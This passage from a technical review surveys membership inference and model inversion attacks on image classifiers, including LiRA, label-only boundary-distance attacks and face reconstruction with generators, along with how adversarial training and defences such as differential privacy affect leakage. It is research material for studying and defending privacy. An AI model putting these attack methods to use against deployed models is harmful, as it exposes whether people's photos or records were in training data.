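2. For each image, record every network's confidence in the correct label as $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability given to that label.
3. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the values from the networks that trained on the image, and another to the values from those that did not.
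4. Query the target network and calculate its own $\phi$ for the image.
5. Divide the density of $\phi$ under the first Gaussian by its density under the second, and flag the image as a member if this ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose that $\phi$ for an odd image has mean 5 and standard deviation 1 in models trained on it, and mean −1 and standard deviation 2 in models that were not. If the target's confidence is 98.2%, then $\phi = 4$, which is about 28 times as likely if the target trained on the image. For an easy image, the means might be 8 and 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases. A confidence of 99.97% then gives $\phi = 8$, which is only 1.06 times as likely if the target trained on the image. LiRA therefore flags the odd image before the easy one, while a single confidence threshold would reverse that order.

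LiRA uses the same kind of experiment as the subset estimator for memorisation scores, but it uses the whole distribution of the networks' confidence rather than only whether each network's answer is right.

### Why average accuracy misses the most exposed images

An attack can have a high average accuracy without identifying anyone reliably. Li and colleagues repeat an example from Carlini and colleagues, in which an attack identifies 0.1% of the members with certainty and guesses on everything else. Its accuracy is only 50.05%, but it is a serious threat to the people it identifies. An attack that does very slightly better than chance on every example could have the same accuracy without seriously threatening any particular person.

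For this reason, recent work reports the TPR at a very low FPR, often 0.1%. In Li and colleagues' experiments each target has about 30,000 non-members, so at that FPR an attack can wrongly flag about 30 of them as members. The table compares seven attacks on CIFAR-100 networks.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence in any class | 75.62 | 0.08 |
| Low loss for the correct label | 75.48 | 0.14 |
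| Entropy of the output, adjusted for the correct label | 75.66 | 0.21 |
| Classifier trained on network outputs | 76.50 | 0.32 |
| Loss adjusted by networks with and without the image | 79.75 | 4.95 |
| Loss adjusted by networks without the image | 76.42 | 19.09 |
| LiRA | 80.31 | 25.71 |

The first and sixth attacks have almost the same accuracy, but at a 0.1% false positive rate the sixth finds more than 200 times as many members. At that rate, the first does worse than random guessing, which would find 0.1% of members.

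Li and colleagues then grouped the images by Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. The first four attacks in the table were least likely to identify the most memorised members. Networks tend to be less confident about these images even after training on them, so a strict threshold excludes them before it excludes easy test images. The three attacks that adjust for each image's difficulty found highly memorised members most often. An average based on the older attacks can therefore be high even when those attacks miss the members whose predictions depend most on their having been in the training set.

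This criticism also applies to Song and colleagues' attacks, but their main comparison holds. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with LiRA, networks trained with PGD-AT still leaked much more membership information than standard ones, consistent with their higher memorisation scores.

### Whether more robustness means more leakage

Li and colleagues compared four adversarial training methods, including two that use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. They ran LiRA with several cropped or mirrored copies of each image. The clean gaps in the table are calculated from their reported accuracies, and robust accuracy is measured with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

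| Dataset and method | Clean gap (points) | Robust accuracy (%) | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 7.2 | 0.0 | 8.20 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 17.0 | 38.8 | 23.78 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 16.2 | 45.2 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with AWP | 10.6 | 45.9 | 10.58 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with AWP | 11.4 | 48.8 | 12.43 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 29.7 | 0.0 | 34.17 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 48.2 | 16.9 | 68.63 |
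| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.0 | 19.7 | 60.23 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT with AWP | 30.9 | 23.9 | 39.92 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with AWP | 44.6 | 23.3 | 57.51 |
| SVHN, standard | 6.6 | 0.0 | 5.27 |
| SVHN, PGD-AT | 11.7 | 45.2 | 10.55 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 11.8 | 47.4 | 10.31 |
| SVHN, PGD-AT with AWP | 11.3 | 43.7 | 8.85 |
| SVHN, TRADES with AWP | 11.2 | 46.2 | 8.54 |

Li and colleagues conclude that, among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness need not increase leakage. The CIFAR results support this. On CIFAR-100, adding AWP to PGD-AT raised robust accuracy by 7 points and cut the TPR from 68.63% to 39.92%. Li and colleagues also write that AWP gave higher robust accuracy than the plain methods on all three datasets, but on SVHN it improved privacy while lowering robust accuracy by 1.5 points for PGD-AT and 1.2 for TRADES.

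The clean gap predicts leakage much better than robust accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, ranking the four adversarial methods by gap gives the same order as ranking them by leakage. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the two rankings differ only in the order of PGD-AT and TRADES, whose gaps differ by less than a point. The correlation between gap and TPR is 0.95 over the five CIFAR-10 rows and 0.97 over the five CIFAR-100 rows.

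This seems to contradict another of Li and colleagues' conclusions, that leakage is only weakly related to the generalisation gap. They found a correlation of just 0.22 on CIFAR-10, but they calculated it across types of data augmentation under standard training, where the gaps all lie between 6.7 and 7.4 points. With so little variation in the gap, other differences between the methods account for most of the variation in leakage. The gap varies far more among the adversarial methods, and there it is strongly related to leakage.

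As a control, the paper's appendix reports results for standard networks trained without random crops and flips. On CIFAR-10, these networks had a gap of 17.1 points, almost the same as PGD-AT, and a TPR of 20.35%, compared with 23.78% for PGD-AT. On CIFAR-100, they had a gap of 46.0 points and a TPR of 54.26%, though the TPR varied by about 11 points between networks. Much of the extra leakage from adversarial training therefore seems to come from its lower test accuracy, and other changes that lower test accuracy by the same amount might cause nearly as much leakage.

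The gap doesn't fully explain the differences in TPR. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT with AWP has nearly the same gap as standard training but a TPR about 6 points higher. The clean gap also didn't reflect large differences in Song and colleagues' experiment with partly altered training sets. Li and colleagues attacked the networks only with unaltered images. An attacker who also used altered images might find more members, particularly for TRADES, where altering the images made Song and colleagues' attack 6 points more accurate.

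Two features of the experiment affect how far these rates apply elsewhere. Each network trained on only about 30,000 images, which widens the gaps and probably raises every TPR in the table. The attacker also knew the training method and had data from the same source. Such an attacker needs more compute to attack a robust network, because all the comparison networks need adversarial training as well.

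### Reducing leakage from robust networks

Since leakage increases with the gap, methods that help robustness carry over to new images should also help privacy. Song and colleagues tested a loss term that pulls the network's outputs for altered images towards those for unaltered ones. On Yale Face, it reduced the robust gap of PGD-AT from 21 to 11 points and attack accuracy from 68.83% to 63.14%. On Fashion-MNIST, attack accuracy fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, but clean training accuracy also fell, from 99.93% to 88.97%.

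Luo and Li designed DeMem to reduce the leakage of high-risk images without harming the rest. It adds the variance of the losses in each batch to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}\,\big)^2 ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the batch average and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Luo and Li attacked ResNet-50 networks with LiRA.

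| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 81.34 | 35.96 | 20.29 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with DeMem | 80.10 | 35.03 | 12.39 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.76 | 44.36 | 12.07 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with DeMem | 80.78 | 42.86 | 8.47 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 50.87 | 15.78 | 67.23 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT with DeMem | 50.51 | 15.63 | 64.65 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.37 | 18.93 | 52.60 |
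| CIFAR-100, TRADES with DeMem | 49.33 | 16.77 | 47.80 |

DeMem reduces leakage considerably on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on CIFAR-100, where leakage is much higher. It lowers accuracy only a little for PGD-AT, but it lowers robust accuracy for TRADES by 1.5 and 2.2 points.

The penalty probably does not work in the way that Luo and Li describe. They say that it limits how far the network memorises high-loss images. Differentiating the total loss shows that it multiplies the weight of image $i$ in each update by

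$$1 + 2\lambda\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}\,).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, an image whose loss is 2 above the average has a weight of 1.8, and one whose loss is 2 below it has a weight of 0.2, so the network trains harder on high-loss images. DeMem might reduce leakage by making the network less confident about its easier images, but the published experiments do not test this.

AWP looks like the better remedy so far. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, adding it to PGD-AT reduced the TPR by 13 and 29 points and raised both clean and robust accuracy. DeMem reduced the TPR by 8 and 3 points. The two studies used different sizes of ResNet, so a direct comparison would be more convincing.

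Softening labels can raise robust accuracy when it concentrates on hard images, but its effect on privacy is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that ordinary label smoothing in standard networks reduced the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 8.20% to 5.22%, but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 34.17% to 39.21%. Nobody seems to have measured how softening only the labels of hard images affects privacy in a robust network.

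### Differential privacy and robustness

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a guarantee. It limits how much the probability of any outcome of training can change when one example is added or removed. If $M$ is the training procedure and $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one example, then for every set of outcomes $S$

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_p}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

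The privacy parameter $\varepsilon_p$ is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The differential privacy guarantee limits the TPR of any membership inference attack to at most $e^{\varepsilon_p}\cdot\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$. With $\varepsilon_p = 1$ and negligible $\delta$, the TPR at 0.1% FPR is at most 0.27%.

The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to every update. It lowers accuracy even without adversarial training. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a standard CIFAR-10 network with $\varepsilon_p = 4.95$. Test accuracy fell from 87.91% to 59.55%, and the attacker's advantage fell from 22.07% to 0.53%. The guarantee at that setting is loose because it allows a TPR of up to 14% at 0.1% FPR.

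Much of the measured protection may come from fitting the data less well. Khalil and colleagues got almost the same result without any noise by using a very strong penalty on large weights, with 59.71% accuracy and an advantage of 0.82%. A milder penalty combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised test accuracy to 91.78% and reduced the advantage to 15.44%.

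Luo and Li combined DP-SGD with PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 50.87% to 31.27% (their abstract gives 20.35%) and robust accuracy from 15.78% to 13.19%. They added very little noise, so the networks had almost no formal privacy guarantee despite the large loss of accuracy.

Whether private networks are less robust depends partly on the measure. Luo and Li cite earlier work in which networks trained with DP-SGD consistently had lower robust accuracy than ordinary ones, and their own results agree. But their private networks kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under attack than the non-private ones did (62% versus 44% on CIFAR-10, and 42% versus 31% on CIFAR-100). This is weak evidence that privacy helps robustness, because low clean accuracy alone can produce the same pattern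 if the few images the private network still classifies correctly are the easiest.

The mathematics of differential privacy can also be used to make a model robust. One defence adds noise inside the network so that a small change to the pixels can change the output only slightly. This limits the influence of the input's pixels but does not protect the training examples. Song and colleagues found that this defence, too, made membership inference more accurate.

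Luo and Li found that, in standard CIFAR-100 networks, DP-SGD reduced test accuracy mostly on images with low memorisation scores, and they conclude that it harms low-risk images too much. The comparison itself partly produces this result. Networks usually misclassify a high-scoring image unless they train on it, so there is little test accuracy to lose on such images. For these images, private training removes the benefit of having been in the training set.

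### How much the attacks matter in practice

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that these attacks are a weak threat outside the laboratory. They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations with datasets, and set five conditions for a real threat:

- Membership must reveal something sensitive about a person with certainty.
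- The model's training accuracy must be no more than 10 points above its test accuracy.
- Its test accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result.
- At least 95% of the examples that the attack flags must be members, when only 10% of all candidates are.
- The attack must be affordable.

No attack met all five criteria. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 27 used a model with too large a gap between training and test performance. LiRA was reliable on most datasets, but it needs 32 to 256 extra networks. Jebreel and colleagues also cite a retest in which LiRA became much weaker against networks trained to avoid overfitting and flagged different images from one run to the next.

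Their point about the share of members is important. If a fraction $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the share of flagged examples that really are members is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}} .$$

With $\pi = 10\%$ and an FPR of 0.1%, Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give a precision of 90% for standard training, 92% for PGD-AT with AWP and 96% for plain PGD-AT. Plain PGD-AT is therefore enough to raise the attack's precision above the 95% threshold. With $\pi = 1\%$, precision falls to 45% for standard training and 71% for plain PGD-AT.

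An attacker can respond with a stricter threshold. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.45% of the members for standard training and 10.52% for PGD-AT, which gives a precision of 96% and 99% even when $\pi = 1\%$. These figures are uncertain, because 0.001% of 30,000 non-members is less than one image. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because a network trained on one of two almost identical photographs may respond to the other as if it had trained on that one too.

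The condition about certainty is harder to defend. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can be sure only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already known. Otherwise, the attacker's record might match someone else's. This is plausible for a record with a few common attributes, but much less so for a photograph of a face or a long medical history. A guess that is 90% likely to be right can also harm a person. The amount of computation LiRA needs is a reasonable objection to treating it as a threat from casual attackers, although one set of comparison networks works for every image, and a developer can use the same attack to check a model before release.

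Khalil and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2026 review, found that some leakage remains in networks that generalise well. They examined the members that an attack identified at 1% FPR in their best network, which had a gap of 8 points. Most of these images, such as one of a cat behind a red net, lay at the edges of their class in the network's internal representation. It is a little surprising that a plain loss threshold was enough to identify them, since Li and colleagues found that such thresholds tend to miss highly memorised images.

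Most adversarially trained networks in these studies would fail the conditions on gap and accuracy. PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 had a clean gap of 17 points in Li and colleagues' experiments and 13 in Song and colleagues'. However, a large gap has been normal for robust networks trained on the original images and is not a sign of careless training. By contrast, one of the newest networks, Huang and colleagues' best classifier, was trained with generated images and has a clean gap below 5 points. Its accuracy is within 5% of the 99.5% that Jebreel and colleagues give as the best result for CIFAR-10. None of the attacks described here was tested on a network of that kind, and a full test would also have to cover the image generator.

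## What the robustness of a single point reveals about its memorisation

Most membership inference attacks use a model's confidence in its prediction for an image. An attacker can instead measure how far they must alter the image to change the prediction. If training on an image makes the model's prediction for it more stable, this measurement might reveal memorisation without confidence values, and perhaps without retraining.

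### Distance to the decision boundary

For a classifier $h$, the distance from an image $x$ with label $y$ to the decision boundary is

$$\mathrm{dist}_h(x,y) = \min\big\{\|x'-x\|_2 : h(x') \ne y\big\}.$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier already gets $x$ wrong. The attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) flags an image as a member of the training set if its distance is above a threshold, which the attacker sets using a similar network of their own.

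The idea comes from linear classifiers. If a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of $p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then an image that it classifies correctly lies at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Each confidence corresponds to exactly one distance. With $\|w\|_2 = 4$, for example, a confidence of 98% means a distance of 0.97. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore learns as much as one who sees the confidence. The correspondence is only approximate for deep networks because their boundaries are curved.

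Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated an image's distance to the decision boundary in three ways. With full access to the network, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the nearest misclassified input. With access only to predicted labels, they used HopSkipJump, which starts from a random input with a different label and moves along the boundary to get closer to the image. The crudest method adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the predicted label stays the same.

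A search of this kind can only overestimate the distance, because a closer misclassified input may exist. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that HopSkipJump, as used in earlier membership attacks, failed to find the shortest distance for more than half of the images. The result depended so much on the random start that the same image could be judged a member in one run and a non-member in another. Searching towards every wrong class and continuing with the closest one fixed this for almost all images.

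### Attacks that see only labels

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. The table gives attack accuracy for networks trained on 30,000 CIFAR-100 images and on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap attack labels every image that the network classifies correctly as a member.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 (%) | MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5 | 53.2 |
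| All confidence values | 88.1 | 55.7 |
| Labels of shifted or rotated copies | 84.6 | 53.9 |
| Distance to the boundary | 88.0 | 57.8 |
| Distance and shifted copies combined | 89.2 | 58.7 |

Distance worked about as well as confidence, but most of the success on CIFAR-100 came from severe overfitting. The gap attack's 83.5% accuracy implies that the network's training accuracy was 67 points above its test accuracy, and measuring the distance raised the attack's accuracy by only 4.5 points.

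The results matter most for defences that hide information, such as MemGuard, which distorts a model's confidence values without changing its predicted labels. On MNIST, MemGuard reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, but the distance attack still reached 57.8%. A developer therefore cannot protect training points just by withholding or distorting confidence values.

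The distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per image, which cost roughly $0.25, to match the version with full access to the network. With fewer than 300 queries, random noise worked better. *OSLO* (2024) adds that label-only attacks usually find few members at a low false positive rate.

Other work supports this observation. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that it takes a larger alteration to change a member's label than a non-member's. In 2022, Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues likewise used adversarial examples to measure membership leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach, estimating how much a model's output varies near an image.

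### Counting the steps of an attack

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, count the iterations an attack needs to turn an image into an adversarial example, and flag the image as a member of the training set if the count is high. They use PGD when they have full access to the network and HopSkipJump when they see only labels. When the model reports confidence, they use SimBA, which tries random changes one at a time.

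They trained four architectures on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (5,000 training images). They then drew 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members at a time and measured the AUROC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

With labels only, counting steps gave a higher AUROC than measuring distance in 9 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, but by more than two points in only two of them. The advantage was larger with PGD on CIFAR-100:

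| CIFAR-100 network | Loss: AUROC (%) | Distance: AUROC (%) | PGD steps: AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 89.24 | 88.37 | 96.12 |
| ResNeXt | 68.47 | 66.16 | 69.31 |
| VGG | 69.95 | 64.69 | 71.47 |
| DenseNet | 73.31 | 66.43 | 73.41 |

Except on the ResNet, the step count was barely better than the loss, which takes a single query to compute. The step count's main advantage over LiRA is speed, since PGD took 33 milliseconds per image, while training one comparison network took about 30 minutes. Xue and colleagues did not compare the step count's accuracy with that of LiRA or similar attacks.

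The step count is probably best understood as another rough measure of distance. PGD moves each pixel by at most a fixed amount per step, so an image that needs many steps is usually one whose boundary is far away. (The paper's introduction places members closer to the boundary. This conflicts with its own description of the distance attack and is probably a slip.)

### The curvature of the loss around an image

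Distance describes where the answer changes. Input loss curvature describes how sharply the loss bends at the image itself. It depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. For the linear classifier above, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) is

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = p\,(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

With $\|w\|_2 = 4$, the curvature is 3.84 at a confidence of 60% and 0.31 at both 98% and 2%, so low curvature can mean that the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

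Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed curvature as a cheap substitute for the memorisation score. They sum the squares of the eigenvalues, so that upward and downward bends don't cancel, and estimate this sum without computing the Hessian:

1. Shift every pixel up or down by 0.001, choosing the directions at random.
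2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original and at the shifted image.
3. Square the length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Average over ten random shifts and over the epochs of training.

This takes one training run instead of the thousands that Feldman and Zhang needed. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, put the reduction at about three orders of magnitude.

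Garg and colleagues compared their curvatures with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, and it rose to 0.90 and 0.87 for the most memorised images. These figures overstate the agreement, because the curvature measure is never negative and most memorisation scores are positive or close to zero, so their cosine similarity would be well above zero even if they were unrelated. For example, two independent lists of exponentially distributed numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The most memorised images probably all have similar scores, in which case the cosine similarity would be high even if the two measures ranked those images differently. A rank correlation would be more informative.

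A test with deliberately wrong labels is more convincing. When Garg and colleagues mislabelled 1% of the training images, a random mislabelled image had higher curvature than a random correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. With 10% mislabelled, the figures fell to 92.9% and 84.3%.

Curvature also identified images that did not rank near the top by memorisation score. In networks trained without a penalty on large weights, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks did not train for long enough to memorise these pairs. The definition of the score could also explain why these images ranked lower. No network can classify two identical images with different labels correctly, so one that trains on both gets each right about half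 the time. When each network trains on 70% of the data, the score of each image is therefore at most about $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$.

Even cheaper proxies exist. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one that simply averages an image's loss over all training epochs.

### Bounds linking curvature, memorisation and privacy

Ravikumar and colleagues proved three inequalities. The main one limits the memorisation score of example $i$ by its curvature in models trained without it:

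$$|\mathrm{mem}(i)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbf{E}\big[\mathrm{Curv}(x_i)\ \text{without}\ i\big] + c ,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The proof assumes that training is stable and generalises well, and that the dataset contains another example close to $x_i$.

The constant $c$ makes the bound nearly useless as a numerical limit because it includes the term $(4n-1)\gamma/B$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ limits the difference between average training loss and expected loss on new data. With 50,000 examples and $\gamma$ at 1% of $B$, this term is about 2,000, while a memorisation score cannot exceed 1.

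The case for a link therefore rests on the data. Ravikumar and colleagues grouped images into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted the highest curvature in each bin, using 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks. The relationship was nearly linear except at the extremes. However, the highest curvature in a bin can be far from typical, so the plot doesn't show how well curvature predicts an individual image's memorisation score.

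Their second inequality limits average curvature for differentially private training, again with terms that grow with the size of the dataset. The third is much more useful. For a privacy parameter $\varepsilon_p$ and $\delta = 0$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon_p} .$$

Let $q$ be the chance of a correct answer with the example in training and $q'$ the chance without it, so that the memorisation score is $q - q'$. Differential privacy requires $q \le e^{\varepsilon_p} q'$, so $q - q' \le q(1 - e^{-\varepsilon_p})$. Since $q \le 1$, the score is at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon_p}$, which is 0.63 for $\varepsilon_p = 1$ but 0.993 for $\varepsilon_p = 5$. This limit also applies to adversarial training if the whole procedure is private. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 240 private networks and re-estimated the scores of the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 images. The average scores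 were far below the limit.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about single images. Average curvature on the training set rose as the image generators began to reproduce training images, but the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the generator copied it. When the researchers removed the ten most copied images and retrained, the curvature of those images in the retrained model roughly followed how much removing them changed the loss, until the model was heavily overfitted.

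### Why members lie far from the boundary and memorised members close to it

Training images tend to lie farther from the boundary than unseen images and have lower curvature on average. This appears to conflict with the finding that the most memorised training images, which are atypical or mislabelled, have the highest curvature and that networks tend to be less confident about them.

A small example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that 90% of images are typical and 10% are atypical, with these distances to the boundary:

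| Image | In models trained on it | In models not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Atypical | 0.3 | 0 |

The average distance is larger for members ($0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.93$) than for non-members ($0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$). But the atypical members, which the model gets right only because it trained on them, have a much smaller distance than the average non-member.

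Suppose an attacker flags every image with a distance above 0.6 as a member. The attack misses the atypical member at 0.3 and wrongly flags a typical non-member at 0.9. If the attacker instead compares each image's distance with the distances for the same image in models trained with and without it, 0.3 is strong evidence of membership for the atypical image, because models not trained on it misclassify it. For the typical image, 0.9 is weak evidence of non-membership.

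This comparison also has an exact relationship to memorisation. A distance greater than $r$ means that the model answers correctly throughout the ball of radius $r$. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of its chance of exceeding $r$, so

$$\mathbf{E}[\mathrm{dist}\ \text{with}\ i] - \mathbf{E}[\mathrm{dist}\ \text{without}\ i] \;=\; \int_0^\infty \mathrm{mem}_r(i)\, dr ,$$

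where $\mathrm{mem}_r$ is the adversarial memorisation score at budget $r$. The difference in distance therefore adds up memorisation over every budget. In the example, the typical image has a clean memorisation score of 0 but still gains 0.1 in distance, because training on it extends the region of correct answers.

Attacks work better when they compare similar images. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could always improve their attack by targeting only outliers, meaning images with few neighbours in the network's internal representation, so that it compared outlying members with outlying non-members. The 2023 attack based on relative distance compares an image with neighbouring points, which approximates comparing it with itself but takes less compute.

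In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024) made the full comparison for curvature. Their attack works like LiRA but uses curvature instead of confidence. They trained 64 networks for each CIFAR dataset and used 52 existing ones for ImageNet. They estimated curvature from the model's outputs on slightly shifted copies of the image, so the attacker doesn't need the weights.

| Attack accuracy | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
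|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 55.57 | 76.29 | 58.50 |
| LiRA | 58.23 | 81.55 | 66.14 |
| Curvature, best version on average | 61.92 | 84.47 | 69.16 |

A second version of the curvature attack found the most members at very low false positive rates on CIFAR-100, but it had lower average accuracy than LiRA on both CIFAR datasets. Curvature seems to contain information about membership that confidence at a single point does not, but which version works best depends on the attacker's aim.

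### What adversarial training does to the signal

The main experiments on distance, step counts and curvature used networks without adversarial training, but results from robust networks show how the signal should change.

PGD-AT pushes the boundary at least $\epsilon$ away from every training image that it fits under attack, and the extra distance carries over only partly to new images. In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the average memorisation score was 0.13 without an attack and 0.49 at 8/255. If the score rose linearly between these points, training on an image increased its ℓ∞ distance to the boundary by about 2.5/255 on average, counting only distances up to 8/255. Because the boundary moves farther away from members than from non-members, distance should be a better indicator of membership than it is in a standard network.

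Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained CIFAR-10 networks on shifted copies of each image. With shifts of up to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the confidence and distance attacks became weaker. But an attack that queried the same shifts became stronger, because the network had learned to recognise those copies of its training images. Adversarial training uses worst-case alterations instead of shifts, so queries with similar alterations should be the most revealing. Song and colleagues' attack, which uses altered images, supports this.

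Adversarial training should also move memorised atypical images away from the decision boundary, which they lie close to in a standard network. In Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained WRN-28-10, nearly all of them were farther from the boundary than the perturbation budget, while robust accuracy on atypical test images was only about 10%. Distance should therefore separate atypical members from atypical non-members well. A single threshold for all images would still misclassify many typical test images as members, because a large share of them also lie beyond the budget. If a robust network never fits an atypical image, the distance is 0 whether or not it was trained on the image, so distance can't reveal membership, but the network hasn't memorised the label either.

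The step-counting attack would need different settings for a robust network. Xue and colleagues limited PGD to perturbations of 3/255. In Song and colleagues' network, nearly all members and about half of the non-members withstand even 8/255, so those points would all reach the maximum count, which would not separate the members among them from the non-members.

Curvature is harder to interpret. Both papers by Ravikumar and colleagues cite a 2019 result that adversarial training lowers input curvature. But Li and colleagues measured higher memorisation scores under PGD-AT than under standard training, so lower curvature doesn't always mean less memorisation. In the linear classifier, if adversarial training cuts $\|w\|_2$ to a third, curvature falls to a ninth at the same confidence, whatever the model has memorised. The proven bound doesn't rule out lower curvature with higher memorisation,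 because its constant is so large.

Curvature is therefore not a fair way to compare memorisation between standard and robust training. It might still rank images within one robust network, but images that the network still confidently misclassifies after training would have low curvature too. One could test this directly with Li and colleagues' 128 networks per training method, by comparing each image's distance and curvature between the networks that trained on it and those that did not.

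## Reconstruction of training data from robust models

In model inversion, the attacker has only the network and tries to produce an image that resembles its training data, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has an image. Most recent work studies attacks on face-recognition networks, where each class is one person, so a recognisable picture of a class exposes that person's face.

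### How model inversion works

The attacker picks a class and searches for an image that the network assigns to it with high confidence. Early attacks adjusted the pixels directly by gradient descent, which rarely produced a recognisable image from a deep network. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) attributed this failure to adversarial examples. A standard network gives high confidence to many unrecognisable inputs, and the search usually ends at one of them. On CIFAR-10, they found that three kinds of inversion attack became feasible against adversarially trained networks.

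Current attacks search only among realistic images. They use a generator $G$, a separate network that turns a list of numbers $w$ into a picture, and look for

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big\{ -\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w) \big\},$$

where $P_T(y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the target network gives to class $y$, and $L_{\text{prior}}$ penalises unrealistic pictures. The most widely used version for large images is the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA). It samples starting values of $w$, improves them over 50 gradient steps and selects the best results. The attacker needs the target network's weights to compute the gradients. The generator has trained on photographs of other people, so it supplies realistic skin and hair, while any likeness to the target person has to come from the target network.

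Inversion produces a picture of what a class looks like rather than a copy of one photograph. In one common benchmark, built from the CelebA set of celebrity photographs, a network trains on about 22 photographs per person, so leaving one out would probably change the reconstruction very little. Inversion therefore tests what a network reveals about a class and doesn't measure how much the network depends on any one image.

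### How researchers score a reconstruction

The usual score is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, assigns to the target person. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) explains that the target network can't do the scoring, because an attack optimised against it may produce a meaningless pattern that it still assigns to the target person. Benchmarks such as *MIBench* (2024) also measure the distance between reconstructions and private photographs in a network's internal representation.

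A second classifier does not fully solve the problem. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) used a multimodal language model to compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. For PPA on a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, attack accuracy was 86.84%, but the language model accepted only 30.26% of the reconstructions. The usual classifier accepted 91% of the reconstructions that the language model accepted and 85% of those that the language model rejected, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups.

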